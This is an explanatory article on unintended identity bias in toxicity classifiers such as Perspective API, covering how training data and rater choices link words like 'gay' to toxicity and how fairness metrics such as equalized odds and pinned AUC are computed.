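# Fairness in Toxicity Classification of Online Comments

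## How a comment gets a toxicity score and what unequal treatment means

Toxicity classifiers are programs that score online comments for rudeness and abuse. News sites and platforms use the scores to decide which comments to publish, hide or pass to a human moderator, and researchers use them to measure how hostile a discussion is. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, reported that early versions of their own classifier gave unreasonably high scores to harmless sentences that name certain groups, such as "I am a gay man". They traced the fault to the training data, where words like "gay" appeared far more often in toxic comments than in comments overall. Outsiders found the same problem in the public scoring tool from Jigsaw, the Google unit where all five authors worked. According to Roberts (2017), in *Google's Jigsaw Expands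 Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias*, the technology site Engadget found that "I am a gay black woman" scored 87% for toxicity, while "I am a man" scored very low.

### From talk page to score

The comments behind the 2017 finding came from Wikipedia. McAndrew and Rothmann explain in *Talk Pages* that every Wikipedia article has a talk page where editors discuss improvements and settle disagreements over content. Some of these discussions turn nasty, and Wikipedia publishes their full history. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2017), in *Ex Machina*, used that history to develop a method that others then followed. They sampled comments from a set of 63 million, asked at least ten crowdworkers whether each sampled comment contained a personal attack, and trained a classifier on the answers. Raters labelled 127,820 talk-page comments as toxic or non-toxic for the classifier that went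 wrong on "I am a gay man".

Dixon and colleagues define a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and that will probably drive the reader out of the discussion. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, gives annotators almost the same definition. Other versions require only one of the two conditions. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API*, by Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), the instructions to Jigsaw's raters let either condition suffice. The rating scale in *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) likewise counts a comment as toxic if it is rude or is otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave. Under these versions, a rude remark is toxic even if it would drive nobody away. Hartmann and colleagues also doubt that toxic comments reliably drive people away, and cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after toxic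 posts were removed from their feeds.

The classifier contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program gives the classifier a labelled comment, compares its output with the raters' label, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process with the next comment. The trained classifier can then score comments that no rater has seen. The toxicity score is a number between 0 and 1, and a higher score means that people are more likely to judge the comment toxic. Conversation AI, the research effort behind Jigsaw's models, describes the score as a measure of similarity to comments that people have called toxic. This description is useful because a harmless comment can resemble toxic ones in its vocabulary alone.

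The meaning of a score of 0.8 depends on how the training labels were recorded and whether the scores were normalised. Suppose seven of ten raters see an attack in a comment. Wulczyn and colleagues could record the majority verdict, and the trained model's score would then estimate the probability that most raters would see an attack. Or they could record the proportion, 0.7, and a score of 0.8 would then estimate that 80% of raters would see one. Jigsaw's public scores can't be read in either way. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw normalised them against a dataset with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, a mix that no real forum resembles, and that the scores track neither the severity of a comment nor the agreement among raters.

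Those public scores come from Perspective API, through which Jigsaw has offered its classifiers for free since 2017. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* schedules the service to end on 31 December 2026. A publisher's software sends it a piece of text and receives a toxicity score, along with scores for narrower attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack if requested. At its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day, and the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. Hartmann and colleagues counted 241 research papers that use or study it. It covers 18 languages, and the language can affect a score more than the content does. AlgorithmWatch found in *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"* that a harmless comment ending "This is my story, as a gay man" scored 30% in English, 71% in German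 and 5% in French.

### Embeddings, pretrained models and fine-tuning

A classifier computes with numbers, so software must first convert the text into them. Wulczyn and colleagues did this by counting words or short runs of characters. Most later classifiers use embeddings, which are lists of numbers, often several hundred long, that represent a word or a whole text. Training tends to give similar lists to words that people use in similar ways, such as "gay" and "lesbian". This lets a classifier cope with wording that was rare in its training comments, but it can also carry an association from one word over to others with similar lists.

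A pretrained model is a language model trained on large amounts of general text before being given a particular task. Google's BERT and its close relative RoBERTa matter most in toxicity research. *Your fairness may vary* (Baldini, Wei and colleagues, 2021) compared more than a dozen pretrained models with between 12 million and 400 million parameters. BERT's standard version has 110 million. Dixon and colleagues' 2017 classifier was a convolutional neural network, an older type of model.

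Fine-tuning is the further training of a pretrained model on labelled examples of one task. It is short compared with pretraining: Baldini and colleagues passed the labelled comments through each model one to three times, and even the largest models took no more than about a day. A fine-tuned toxicity classifier learns from both the general text used in pretraining and the labelled comments, so an unwanted association with an identity term (a word that names a demographic group, such as "gay" or "Muslim") could come from either.

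### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

To act on a score, a site needs a threshold above which it treats a comment as toxic. The Coral Project, which makes comment software for publishers, offers a plugin that by default rejects comments with a Perspective score above 0.8. Jigsaw has given an example in which a naively trained model scores "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today." at 0.82. At its default setting, the plugin would reject a comment with that score.

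A false positive is a non-toxic comment that the classifier flags as toxic, and a false negative is a toxic comment that it misses. The false positive rate is the share of non-toxic comments that it flags. The false negative rate is the share of toxic comments that it misses, and the true positive rate is the share that it catches. To compare groups, researchers compare all comments that mention a given identity (the subgroup) with all other comments (the background). Here are invented counts for one classifier at one threshold.

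| Comments | Toxic, flagged | Toxic, missed | Non-toxic, flagged | Non-toxic, passed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Background (1,000) | 80 | 20 | 45 | 855 |
| Mentioning Muslims (200) | 48 | 12 | 28 | 112 |

The classifier misses a fifth of the toxic comments in both rows. But it flags 45 of 900 harmless background comments (5%) and 28 of 140 harmless comments that mention Muslims (20%). Such a measured difference is called a disparity. With a higher threshold, the classifier would flag fewer of those 140 harmless comments but miss more toxic ones.

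Real counts are similar to those in the first row. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, the automatic detector flagged 32 of 654 posts that human annotators considered non-toxic, again about 5%. Thirteen of them criticised AI products or companies in strong language, nine disagreed with the other side without insulting anyone, and three were written by people reporting harassment they had received. The remaining seven were jokes, quotations and similar posts.

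### Statistical parity and equalized odds

Whether the classifier in the table treats the two sets of comments unequally depends on what ought to be equal. Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, asks for the same share of flagged comments in each group. Write Ŷ = 1 when the classifier flags a comment and A = 1 when the comment mentions the identity in question. Then statistical parity is the condition

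Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

The invented classifier fails it badly, since it flags 12.5% of background comments and 38% of those that mention Muslims. Part of that gap is legitimate. In the table, 10% of background comments are toxic, against 30% of those that mention Muslims, as one might expect since people often attack Muslims online. A perfect classifier would flag exactly those shares and still fail. To bring the subgroup's rate down to 12.5%, the site could flag only 25 of the subgroup's 200 comments, and at least 35 of the 60 toxic ones would stay up.

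Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raised this objection about loans in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. If groups repay at different rates, statistical parity rules out even a perfect prediction of who will repay. They also objected that a lender can satisfy statistical parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. A website could likewise satisfy it by removing abusive comments from the background and the same percentage of comments about Muslims at random.

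Their alternative, equalized odds, compares like with like. Let Y = 1 when a comment really is toxic and Y = 0 when it is not. Equalized odds requires

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

With y = 1, this condition requires true positive rates to be equal in both groups, and with y = 0, it requires the same of false positive rates. A perfect classifier always meets it, even if comments about one group are toxic more often than comments about the other, so it suits toxicity better than statistical parity. Baldini and colleagues measure the violation as the larger of the two gaps between groups. In the table, the gap in true positive rates is zero and the gap in false positive rates is 15 percentage points, so the violation is 0.15. If the classifier flagged 7 of the 140 harmless comments about Muslims instead of 28, the violation would be zero, and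 the classifier would still flag 27.5% of all comments about Muslims.

An important weakness of equalized odds here is that it depends on the labels being correct. If raters tend to call harmless comments toxic when the comments mention gay people, a classifier that copies their mistake can satisfy it perfectly. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) state that they assume reliable labels and that this assumption does not hold everywhere. They also warn that the choice of threshold can drastically change the size of a disparity, so they prefer measures based on AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one.

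### Bias in the model, unfairness in its use

A disparity in error rates is a fact about a model. It does not yet tell us who gets hurt. Dixon and colleagues keep the two matters apart by their choice of words. Every toxicity model has an intended bias, towards giving toxic comments higher scores. It has an unintended bias if it performs better on comments about some groups than on comments about others. They reserve "fairness" for the effect on people once somebody puts the model to use. (Usage varies: Baldini and colleagues apply the word "bias" to unequal outcomes for people as well.)

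Their example is a model that scores every comment containing the word "gay" above the threshold, whether or not the comment is toxic. If a website deletes every comment above the threshold, its users can hardly discuss any subject in which the word naturally comes up, which is unfair to those who want to. Another website might publish comments only after moderators have read them, starting with the highest scores. Comments containing "gay" are then read and published first, and people who wrote other comments are at a disadvantage because they have to wait. If the moderators release all the comments together in a batch, the same bias may make no difference to any author.

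The example assumes that moderators judge comments independently of the score. If they defer to it, the second website ends up close to the first. Still, the example shows why a disparity alone is not enough to determine whether a system is unfair. It also fits Conversation AI's advice to early users of Perspective, which was to use the scores to help human moderators choose what to review and not to automate moderation, because the models make too many errors. A plugin that rejects comments at 0.8 goes against that advice.

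Where scores do decide what stays up, a false positive removes harmless speech about a group, often speech by its members about their own lives. Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser (2020) recount in *Confronting Abusive Language Online* that Black activists have reported Facebook deleting posts in which they describe their experiences of racism. A false negative leaves abuse of the group up for its members to read. The same group can be subject to both errors. Hartmann and colleagues conclude from later studies that Perspective flags LGBTQIA+ content too often yet misses much hatred of marginalised groups, especially when the hatred is implicit and takes background knowledge to recognise. Moving the threshold cannot fix both problems, because reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other.

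### The identity mentioned and the identity of the author

Hardt and colleagues had in mind loan applicants, who belong to groups, whereas a comment only mentions a group. Dixon and colleagues grouped comments by the identity terms they contain, and Baldini and colleagues grouped them by content, both because information about authors and readers is usually unavailable. A Muslim woman's comment about football therefore counts as background, while someone else's rant against Muslims falls in the Muslim subgroup. The groups also overlap. In the test portion of Jigsaw's large set of news-site comments, Baldini and colleagues found that 40% of the texts in the male subgroup also belonged to the female one.

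Other studies examine how classifiers treat different groups of writers. Fortune (2019) reported on research by the University of Washington, Carnegie Mellon and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which found that Perspective often classified comments in African-American vernacular as toxic. Kiritchenko and colleagues cite a 2019 finding that some leading detectors were 1.5 times as likely to mark a post as offensive if its writer was Black. Neither such posts nor queer slang need contain an identity term, so a classifier could treat "I am a gay man" correctly and still flag harmless slang. At a threshold of 0.5, one classifier flagged 7.81% of the examples in *SLAyiNG* (2025), a collection of harmless uses of queer slang, and another flagged 31.16%. The flagged expressions included ordinary drag slang such as "throw shade" as well as reclaimed slurs.

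## How identity words become linked to toxicity in the comments and their labels

A toxicity classifier learns from comments and the labels raters give them, and either can introduce a link between "gay" and toxicity. People may use the word mostly to insult someone, or raters may label harmless comments toxic because they contain it. Borkan and colleagues add a third possible source, how researchers choose comments for labelling. This choice had a large effect in the Wikipedia data.

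### Choosing comments from Wikipedia

Personal attacks on talk pages usually disappear soon after they are posted, so a snapshot of the pages would miss most of them. Wulczyn and colleagues therefore used the edit histories. They compared each version of a page with the previous one, kept the added text, and filtered out messages from bots and administrative templates. This left 63 million comments, written between 2004 and 2015, from which they sampled.

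They first drew 37,611 of these comments at random. By majority vote, only 0.9% (about 340) contained a personal attack, too few to train a classifier well. So they added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five comments from around the time of each block. Attacks made up 16.9% of this second group and 11.7% of the two groups combined.

These figures mean that about 97% of the labelled attacks came from the comments of blocked users, who may not be typical attackers. When Wulczyn and colleagues later ran their classifier over all the comments from 2015, they estimated that only 18% of attacks led to a warning or a block within a week. The training data therefore over-represents attackers who were caught and the words they favoured.

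Dixon and colleagues used toxicity labels from a companion set. Perspective API's website describes it as about 160,000 talk-page comments rated by 5,000 crowdworkers, which matches the 127,820 comments they used for training plus the 31,866 they kept for testing. In the test portion, 9.6% of comments are toxic. A random sample of talk-page comments has about a tenth as many attacks, which suggests that this set, too, contains many comments from blocked users.

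### The arithmetic of "gay" and "white"

Dixon and colleagues drew up a list of 51 identity terms and published the frequencies of 13 of them, in toxic comments and in comments overall. "Gay" appears in 3% of toxic comments and 0.5% of all comments. To learn what share of the comments containing "gay" are toxic, one needs Bayes' rule:

Pr(toxic | word) = Pr(word | toxic) × Pr(toxic) / Pr(word).

If the training comments are toxic as often as the test comments, the result for "gay" is 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005, or about 58%. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for every word.

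| Word | In toxic comments | In all comments | Share of comments with the word that are toxic (calculated) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | 19% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
| islam | 0.10% | 0.08% | 12% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
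| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 10% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

The calculated shares are rough because the published frequencies are rounded. The 3% for "gay" could be anywhere from 2.5% to 3.5%, so the share of comments containing the word that are toxic could be anywhere from 48% to 68%. The shares for rare words are much less certain. "Bisexual" appears in about 38 of the 127,820 training comments, and probably only one or two are toxic.

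"Gay" is about 13 times as common in toxic comments as in non-toxic ones, while "white" is only 1.3 times as common, a difference far too large to come from rounding. The ratio for "black" is close to that for "white", which is a little surprising given how often racist abuse comes up in discussions of these classifiers. Racist abuse may use other words, or harmless uses of "black" as a colour may far outnumber the hostile ones.

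The 58% applies to the labelled sample, not to Wikipedia as a whole. Suppose that only 1% of ordinary talk-page comments are toxic, and that "gay" appears in the same share of toxic comments, and the same share of non-toxic comments, as in the sample. Then about 11% of ordinary comments containing "gay" would be toxic. Adding blocked users' comments gave the classifier enough attacks to learn from, but it also meant that most of the sampled comments containing "gay" were toxic, even though the word usually appears in harmless comments.

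### Why the classifier relies on the word

The training set has about 640 comments containing "gay", of which about 370 are toxic and 270 are harmless. The quickest way to reduce the classifier's errors on these comments is to raise the score whenever "gay" appears, since that helps with 370 comments and hurts with 270. Doing the same for "white" would increase errors, because nearly 790 of the roughly 900 training comments containing that word are harmless.

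A classifier could do better by learning when "gay" is an insult and when it is a description. Dixon and colleagues note that their type of model can learn such distinctions from context. But training corrects a model only when it makes an error on an example, and the data had too few harmless uses of the word to correct a model that ignored context. The model overgeneralised and treated the word itself as evidence of toxicity.

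If all you know about a comment from this sample is that it contains "gay", the best estimate of the probability that it is toxic is 58%. The mistake is to keep that estimate after reading the rest of the comment. "I am a gay man" contains nothing hostile, but it also has no words typical of harmless comments that could lower the score.

This is also why short comments suffer most. In a comment of two hundred words, an identity term is one signal among many, whereas in a comment of five words it may be the only distinctive one. The data made things worse, because toxic comments tend to be short, and Dixon and colleagues found that the toxic share of comments containing an identity term varied with length. Borkan and colleagues later examined the first public version of Perspective's toxicity model on real comments of under 100 characters. For those that mentioned homosexuality, the scores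 of harmless and toxic comments overlapped almost completely. (Dixon and colleagues' remedy was to add harmless examples of each term until its toxic share matched the overall share for comments of similar length.)

### Civil Comments

Counting identity words misses many comments about a group. For example, a remark about "same-sex marriage" concerns gay people without using the word "gay". To catch such remarks, Borkan and colleagues had people read the comments and record which identities each one mentioned.

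Borkan and colleagues took their comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform for news sites that closed in 2017. Crowdworkers rated about 1.8 million comments for toxicity. For 450,000 of them, raters also marked the genders, sexual orientations, religions, races and disabilities that the comment referred to. Borkan and colleagues used models to select some of these 450,000 so that raters would often see identity content. According to Hugging Face's *civil comments* page, each toxicity label is the fraction of raters who chose it, so the dataset preserves some information about disagreement.

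Overall, 8.0% of the comments are toxic. The share rises to 13.7% for comments that mention women, 15.0% for men, 21.3% for transgender people, 22.8% for heterosexual people and 28.4% for homosexual people. The overall figure is only a rough baseline because it includes more than a million comments that nobody checked for identities. Still, all five subgroups are well above it, including men and heterosexual people, whom few would consider usual targets of abuse. Arguments about gender and sexuality probably get heated whichever group a comment mentions.

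Civil Comments has nearly 7,900 harmless comments that mention homosexuality, while the Wikipedia set has roughly 270 harmless comments containing "gay", so a classifier trained on Civil Comments has more harmless examples to learn from. The identity is also less strongly linked to toxicity in Civil Comments, but a classifier can still learn to treat mentions of it as a sign of toxicity.

### Instructions to the raters

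Toxicity labels are strangers' answers to a question, and the wording of that question matters. A strict definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to make a user leave, while rudeness alone satisfies a looser one. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the looser definition to the instructions behind Perspective's main model. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022), a study by researchers at Google and Jigsaw, the main text uses the strict definition, but the form that raters filled in describes a toxic comment as "rude, disrespectful, unreasonable, or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave".

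The word "otherwise" could be read as assuming that all rude comments drive people away, in which case the two versions nearly coincide. But raters have to consider whether someone would leave only when a comment is polite. Whether a calm statement that homosexuality is abnormal counts as toxic then depends on whom the rater imagines reading it, and the form gives no instruction about this. A straight rater who pictures someone like himself may well answer differently from a gay rater who does the same.

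Rieder and Skop report that raters also judged the comments in Perspective's main training data out of context. When a comment in Civil Comments was a reply, raters could not see the comment it answered, according to TensorFlow's description of the dataset. In *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations*, raters judged a higher proportion of comments toxic when they could see the context. The ratio of toxic to non-toxic judgements also varied with the raters' gender, age and political orientation.

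The form has a box for comments that are in a foreign language or incomprehensible for another reason, such as gibberish or "different dialect". Wulczyn and colleagues dropped comments that most of their workers flagged as not being English. A similar rule here could remove comments in African-American English (AAE) from the training data, leaving the classifier few harmless examples of the dialect. Language-identification software can have the same effect. According to *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), widely used programs are more likely to mistake AAE for a foreign language.

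### Dialect and the labels

When comments in AAE do reach the raters, the labels can be biased against them. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that features of AAE correlated with higher toxicity ratings in tweet datasets commonly used to train hate speech detectors. Models trained on these datasets learned the association and were up to twice as likely to label a tweet as offensive if it was in AAE or if its author identified as African American.

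Sap and colleagues then tested whether the raters' assumptions were part of the cause. They told some raters that a tweet was in AAE, and those raters were significantly less likely to call it offensive. The wording was the same, so the difference must come from what the raters believed about the tweet. The experiment doesn't prove that the lower ratings are right, because some raters may have held back for fear of seeming racist. But a rater who misreads the dialect seems unlikely to be the better judge of whether a tweet is offensive.

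Raters' beliefs also affect the labels. More conservative raters, and raters who score highly on a scale of racist beliefs, are less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate AAE as toxic. If such raters make up much of a crowd, a classifier trained on the crowd's labels will learn to miss abuse of Black people and to flag their ordinary speech.

Hiring experts to label comments does not solve the problem either. An early study of tweets, recounted by Goyal and colleagues, found that amateurs were more likely than feminist and anti-racist activists to mislabel content as racist or sexist. But *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* found that a classifier trained on expert labels flagged tweets in Black-aligned language as sexist at nearly twice the rate of tweets in white-aligned language.

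### Three pools of raters

Goyal and colleagues directly tested whether raters' identities affect their ratings. They recruited American raters aged 18 to 35 in three pools: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. All three pools rated the same 25,500 comments from Civil Comments, chosen so that a third mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest mentioned neither. Each comment received five ratings from each pool, for a total of 382,500.

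On average the pools differed very little. The odds of a control rater calling a comment toxic were 0.957 times those of an LGBTQ rater. If LGBTQ raters called 20% of comments toxic, for example, control raters would call 19.3% toxic. With so many ratings, even that difference is statistically significant. The control and African American pools did not differ significantly in their toxicity ratings. The gaps were wider for threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.82 times those of the LGBTQ pool and 0.71 times those of the African American pool.

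The pools disagreed about some individual comments, but the differences went both ways and mostly cancelled out in the averages. On a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", the control pool's mean rating differed by at least one point from the African American pool's on 12.4% of comments, and from the LGBTQ pool's on 12.5%. Of the comments with differences this large, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those on which the pools' mean ratings were the same.

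These percentages probably overstate the effect of raters' identity. Two pools of only five raters drawn from the same population would also differ by a point on some comments. Comments about race or sexuality may divide raters within every pool, which would make chance gaps between pools larger.

The individual comments are more persuasive, though Goyal and colleagues picked them from the 100 with the largest gaps. One reads "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family." The control pool rated it toxic four-fifths of the time, and the LGBTQ pool never did. The control raters made the same mistake as the classifier that rated "I am a gay man" toxic. Another comment called homosexuality and transgender sex deviations from normal human behaviour. The LGBTQ pool always rated it toxic, and the control pool never did. The African American pool disagreed with the control pool in much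 the same way. A comment that pointedly added the race of a killer and his victims to a news story was always rated toxic by the African American pool and never by the control pool.

In a much larger survey, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues asked 17,280 people to judge random comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to flag a comment as toxic. Goyal and colleagues found a small average difference in the same direction for LGBTQ raters. The finding about harassment suggests that experience of abuse accounts for some of the apparent effect of identity.

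### What a correct label would be

In 2017, Wulczyn and colleagues were already asking "who defines the truth" about a comment, and they knew little about their 4,053 raters. Agreement among these raters was modest, at 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Even that figure comes only from raters who qualified by giving the answers the researchers thought correct to at least 70% of a set of test questions.

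One response is to have more people rate each comment. Wulczyn and colleagues used some raters' answers to predict the majority verdict of ten others. A single rater achieved an AUC of 0.885, and a group of ten achieved 0.985. A label from ten raters is therefore quite a stable estimate of what this particular crowd thinks. But if most of the crowd misjudges a certain kind of comment in the same way, adding more raters from that crowd will make the labels more consistent without correcting the error.

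Another response is to train on the share of raters who see an attack instead of the majority verdict. This improved the classifiers of Wulczyn and colleagues, even at predicting the majority verdict. But small groups still have little influence on the label. Goyal and colleagues put the LGBTQ share of the American population at 4.5%. If raters are a random sample of Americans, a panel of ten has a 37% chance of including at least one LGBTQ person. A comment that all LGBTQ raters but no others found toxic would get an average label of 0.045, and the classifier would learn to treat it as harmless.

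Goyal and colleagues recommend having members of the group that a comment is about label it, because they know the language and suffer the abuse. This rule is too simple for comments about two groups, such as an argument between gay Catholics and their bishops, and Goyal and colleagues admit that they don't know what to do when pools of raters disagree. Members of a group can also be prejudiced against it.

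A site could instead define a correct label as the decision its own moderators would make. Rieder and Skop describe how Jigsaw used 16 million moderated comments provided by the New York Times to build a separate set of models, including one that estimates how likely the newspaper's moderators are to reject a comment. This definition makes clear who decides which labels are correct, but it is narrow, and other news outlets now use the model with the Times's standards built in.

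The choice of raters matters for fairness because every error rate depends on which labels are treated as correct. Suppose that 100 comments mention gay people and a classifier flags 30 of them. A general crowd labels exactly those 30 as toxic, so the classifier's false positive and false negative rates are both zero. LGBTQ raters also label 30 comments as toxic, but the classifier flagged only 20 of those. By their labels, it flags 10 of 70 harmless comments, a false positive rate of 14%, and misses 10 of 30 toxic ones, a false negative rate of 33%. If its false positive rate on background comments is 5%, the same classifier appears lenient towards comments about gay people under the crowd's labels and harsh under the LGBTQ raters' labels.

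Goyal and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned a BERT model on each pool's ratings. On HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech detectors, the model trained on LGBTQ ratings did best, with an AUC of 0.792 against 0.746 for the control model and 0.709 for the African American model. On the test portion of Civil Comments, which ordinary crowdworkers labeled, the LGBTQ model came last with 0.869, behind the control model with 0.903 and the African American model with 0.914. Part of the reason may be that models score higher on this test when they agree with ordinary crowdworkers, although this can't explain why the African American model beat the control model there.

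Few people would dispute some labels. For example, "I am a gay man" is harmless, so a high toxicity score for it is an error. Borkan and colleagues rely on such clear cases when they test classifiers on simple made-up sentences as well as real comments. Simple sentences don't help with sarcasm, reclaimed slurs and polite contempt, which raters disagree about.

By 2025 some researchers were building datasets that keep each rater's judgement together with information about the rater and the conversation. With such data, anyone can recompute a disparity using the labels of a different group of raters. This is impossible for Perspective because Jigsaw never documented who its raters were, as Hartmann and colleagues point out. They add that most toxicity benchmarks are based on the same rating scheme as Perspective's training data. A classifier that does well on them can reproduce that scheme,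 including any mistakes the raters shared.

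## Measuring disparities in toxicity scores

To measure a disparity, researchers need test comments and must know whether each one is toxic and which groups it mentions. Some researchers write the comments from templates, and others have people label real ones.

### Template sentences and real comments

Dixon and colleagues wrote templates with a slot for an identity term, which produce sentences such as "gay people are just like everyone else" and "gay people are gross and universally terrible". They filled the slots from their list of about 50 terms and got 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, with roughly 1,500 for each term. The sentences about Muslims are identical to those about Canadians except for the term, so any difference in scores must come from the term. The template also fixes the label in advance, so the test doesn't depend on raters' judgement.

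The drawback of template sentences is that they don't resemble real comments. Borkan and colleagues tested Perspective's models on both and found larger disparities on the real comments. The groups that fared worst on the templates also tended to fare worst on the real comments, so a bad result on templates is informative. A good result is much less so, because the sentences are so simple that only a strong association with a particular word will change their scores much. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off in fairness benchmarks generally. Templates offer control but little linguistic variety, while natural text is varied but carries its own biases.

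Testers can use real comments from the Civil Comments dataset, where raters marked the identities mentioned. But comments about Muslims and comments about men differ in topic, length and hostility as well as in the group they mention, so a gap between their error rates reflects all of these differences and any mistakes in the labels. The raters also chose identities from a fixed list with no category for age or nationality, although the template terms include "elderly" and "Mexican".

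### Error rates at a threshold

All the main metrics can be worked out by hand on eight invented comments. Four mention a certain group and four do not.

| | Scores of non-toxic comments | Scores of toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup | 0.3, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.95 |
| Background | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.9 |

Equalized odds is a condition that a classifier either meets or fails. To measure how far a classifier falls short of it, Dixon and colleagues calculate the false positive rate (FPR) for the whole test set and for each identity term t in their list T, and add up the differences. They do the same with the false negative rate (FNR):

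False positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR_t|, summed over all t in T

False negative equality difference = Σ |FNR − FNR_t|, summed over all t in T

The example has only one group, so each sum has a single term. Its value depends heavily on the threshold.

| Threshold | FPR, subgroup | FPR, background | FNR, subgroup | FNR, background | False positive difference | False negative difference |
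|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.25 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.65 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Dixon and colleagues chose the threshold at which the overall false positive and false negative rates are equal, which here is anything between 0.5 and 0.6. At 0.8, the default in the Coral Project's plugin, both differences disappear and the classifier satisfies equalized odds. At 0.25, it flags every harmless comment about the group and none from the background. The zeros in the last row are the right measurement for a site that will only ever use 0.8. But Jigsaw supplied its scores to many sites that chose their own thresholds, so it had good reason to want a measure that did not depend on the threshold.

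*Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah, 2021), which collected metrics from 146 papers, points out that the sums also aren't divided by the number of groups, so a longer list of terms produces a larger "bias" from the same classifier. Dixon and colleagues report a false positive equality difference of 74.13 for their original model. A sum over 51 terms can't exceed 51 for a single model, so the figure presumably adds up the results from the ten copies they trained. If so, a term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points on average, which is much easier to interpret than the sum.

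Some researchers divide one group's error rate by the other's instead of subtracting. Czarnowska and colleagues advise against reporting these ratios alone. An increase from 0.1% to 0.3% triples the error rate but adds two errors per thousand comments, while an increase from 40% to 60% multiplies the rate by only 1.5 but adds two hundred errors per thousand.

### Pinned AUC and its failure

AUC needs no threshold, because it depends only on how often a toxic comment scores higher than a non-toxic one. The eight comments form 16 pairs of one toxic and one non-toxic comment. The classifier orders 15 of them correctly, for an AUC of 0.94. In the remaining pair, it scores a non-toxic comment about the group (0.6) above a toxic background comment (0.5).

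Calculating AUC separately for each group does not reveal whether a model scores one group's comments higher than the others'. Dixon and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated scores for comments containing "tall", "average" or "short", where the "short" comments, toxic and harmless alike, scored much higher than the others. The AUC was 0.93 within each group but 0.79 for all three groups together. The lower combined AUC indicated a problem but not which group was affected.

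Their solution was pinned AUC. To calculate it for a term t, one draws a sample s(D_t) from the comments with that term and an equally large sample s(D) from the full test set, then takes the AUC of the two combined:

pAUC_t = AUC(s(D_t) + s(D)), where |s(D_t)| = |s(D)|

In the simulation, pinned AUC was 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the other two, so it pointed to the right group.

The same researchers, joined by Borkan, later warned in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) that the metric can hide bias unless testers carefully control the mix of toxic and non-toxic comments. In the example of the eight comments, the subgroup makes up half the test set, so it supplies three-quarters of the pinned sample, and pinned AUC averages 0.953. If the scores keep the same pattern and the subgroup is still half the test set, but 90% of its comments are toxic, pinned AUC rises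 to 0.985. If only 10% are toxic, it falls to 0.868. Pinned AUC changes even though the classifier doesn't, because there are more or fewer non-toxic subgroup comments for the classifier to rank in the wrong order.

This is a problem for a toxicity metric because comments that mention often-attacked groups are more likely to be toxic, which can make a classifier that over-flags those comments look better. The problem does not affect Dixon and colleagues' results on the templates, where every term has the same mix of toxic and non-toxic examples, but it does affect results on real comments.

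### Three AUCs for each group

Borkan and colleagues replaced pinned AUC with three separate figures. Write D⁺ and D⁻ for the toxic and non-toxic background comments, and D_g⁺ and D_g⁻ for those that mention group g. ("Positive" here means toxic.) Then:

Subgroup AUC = AUC(D_g⁻ + D_g⁺)

BPSN AUC = AUC(D⁺ + D_g⁻)

BNSP AUC = AUC(D⁻ + D_g⁺)

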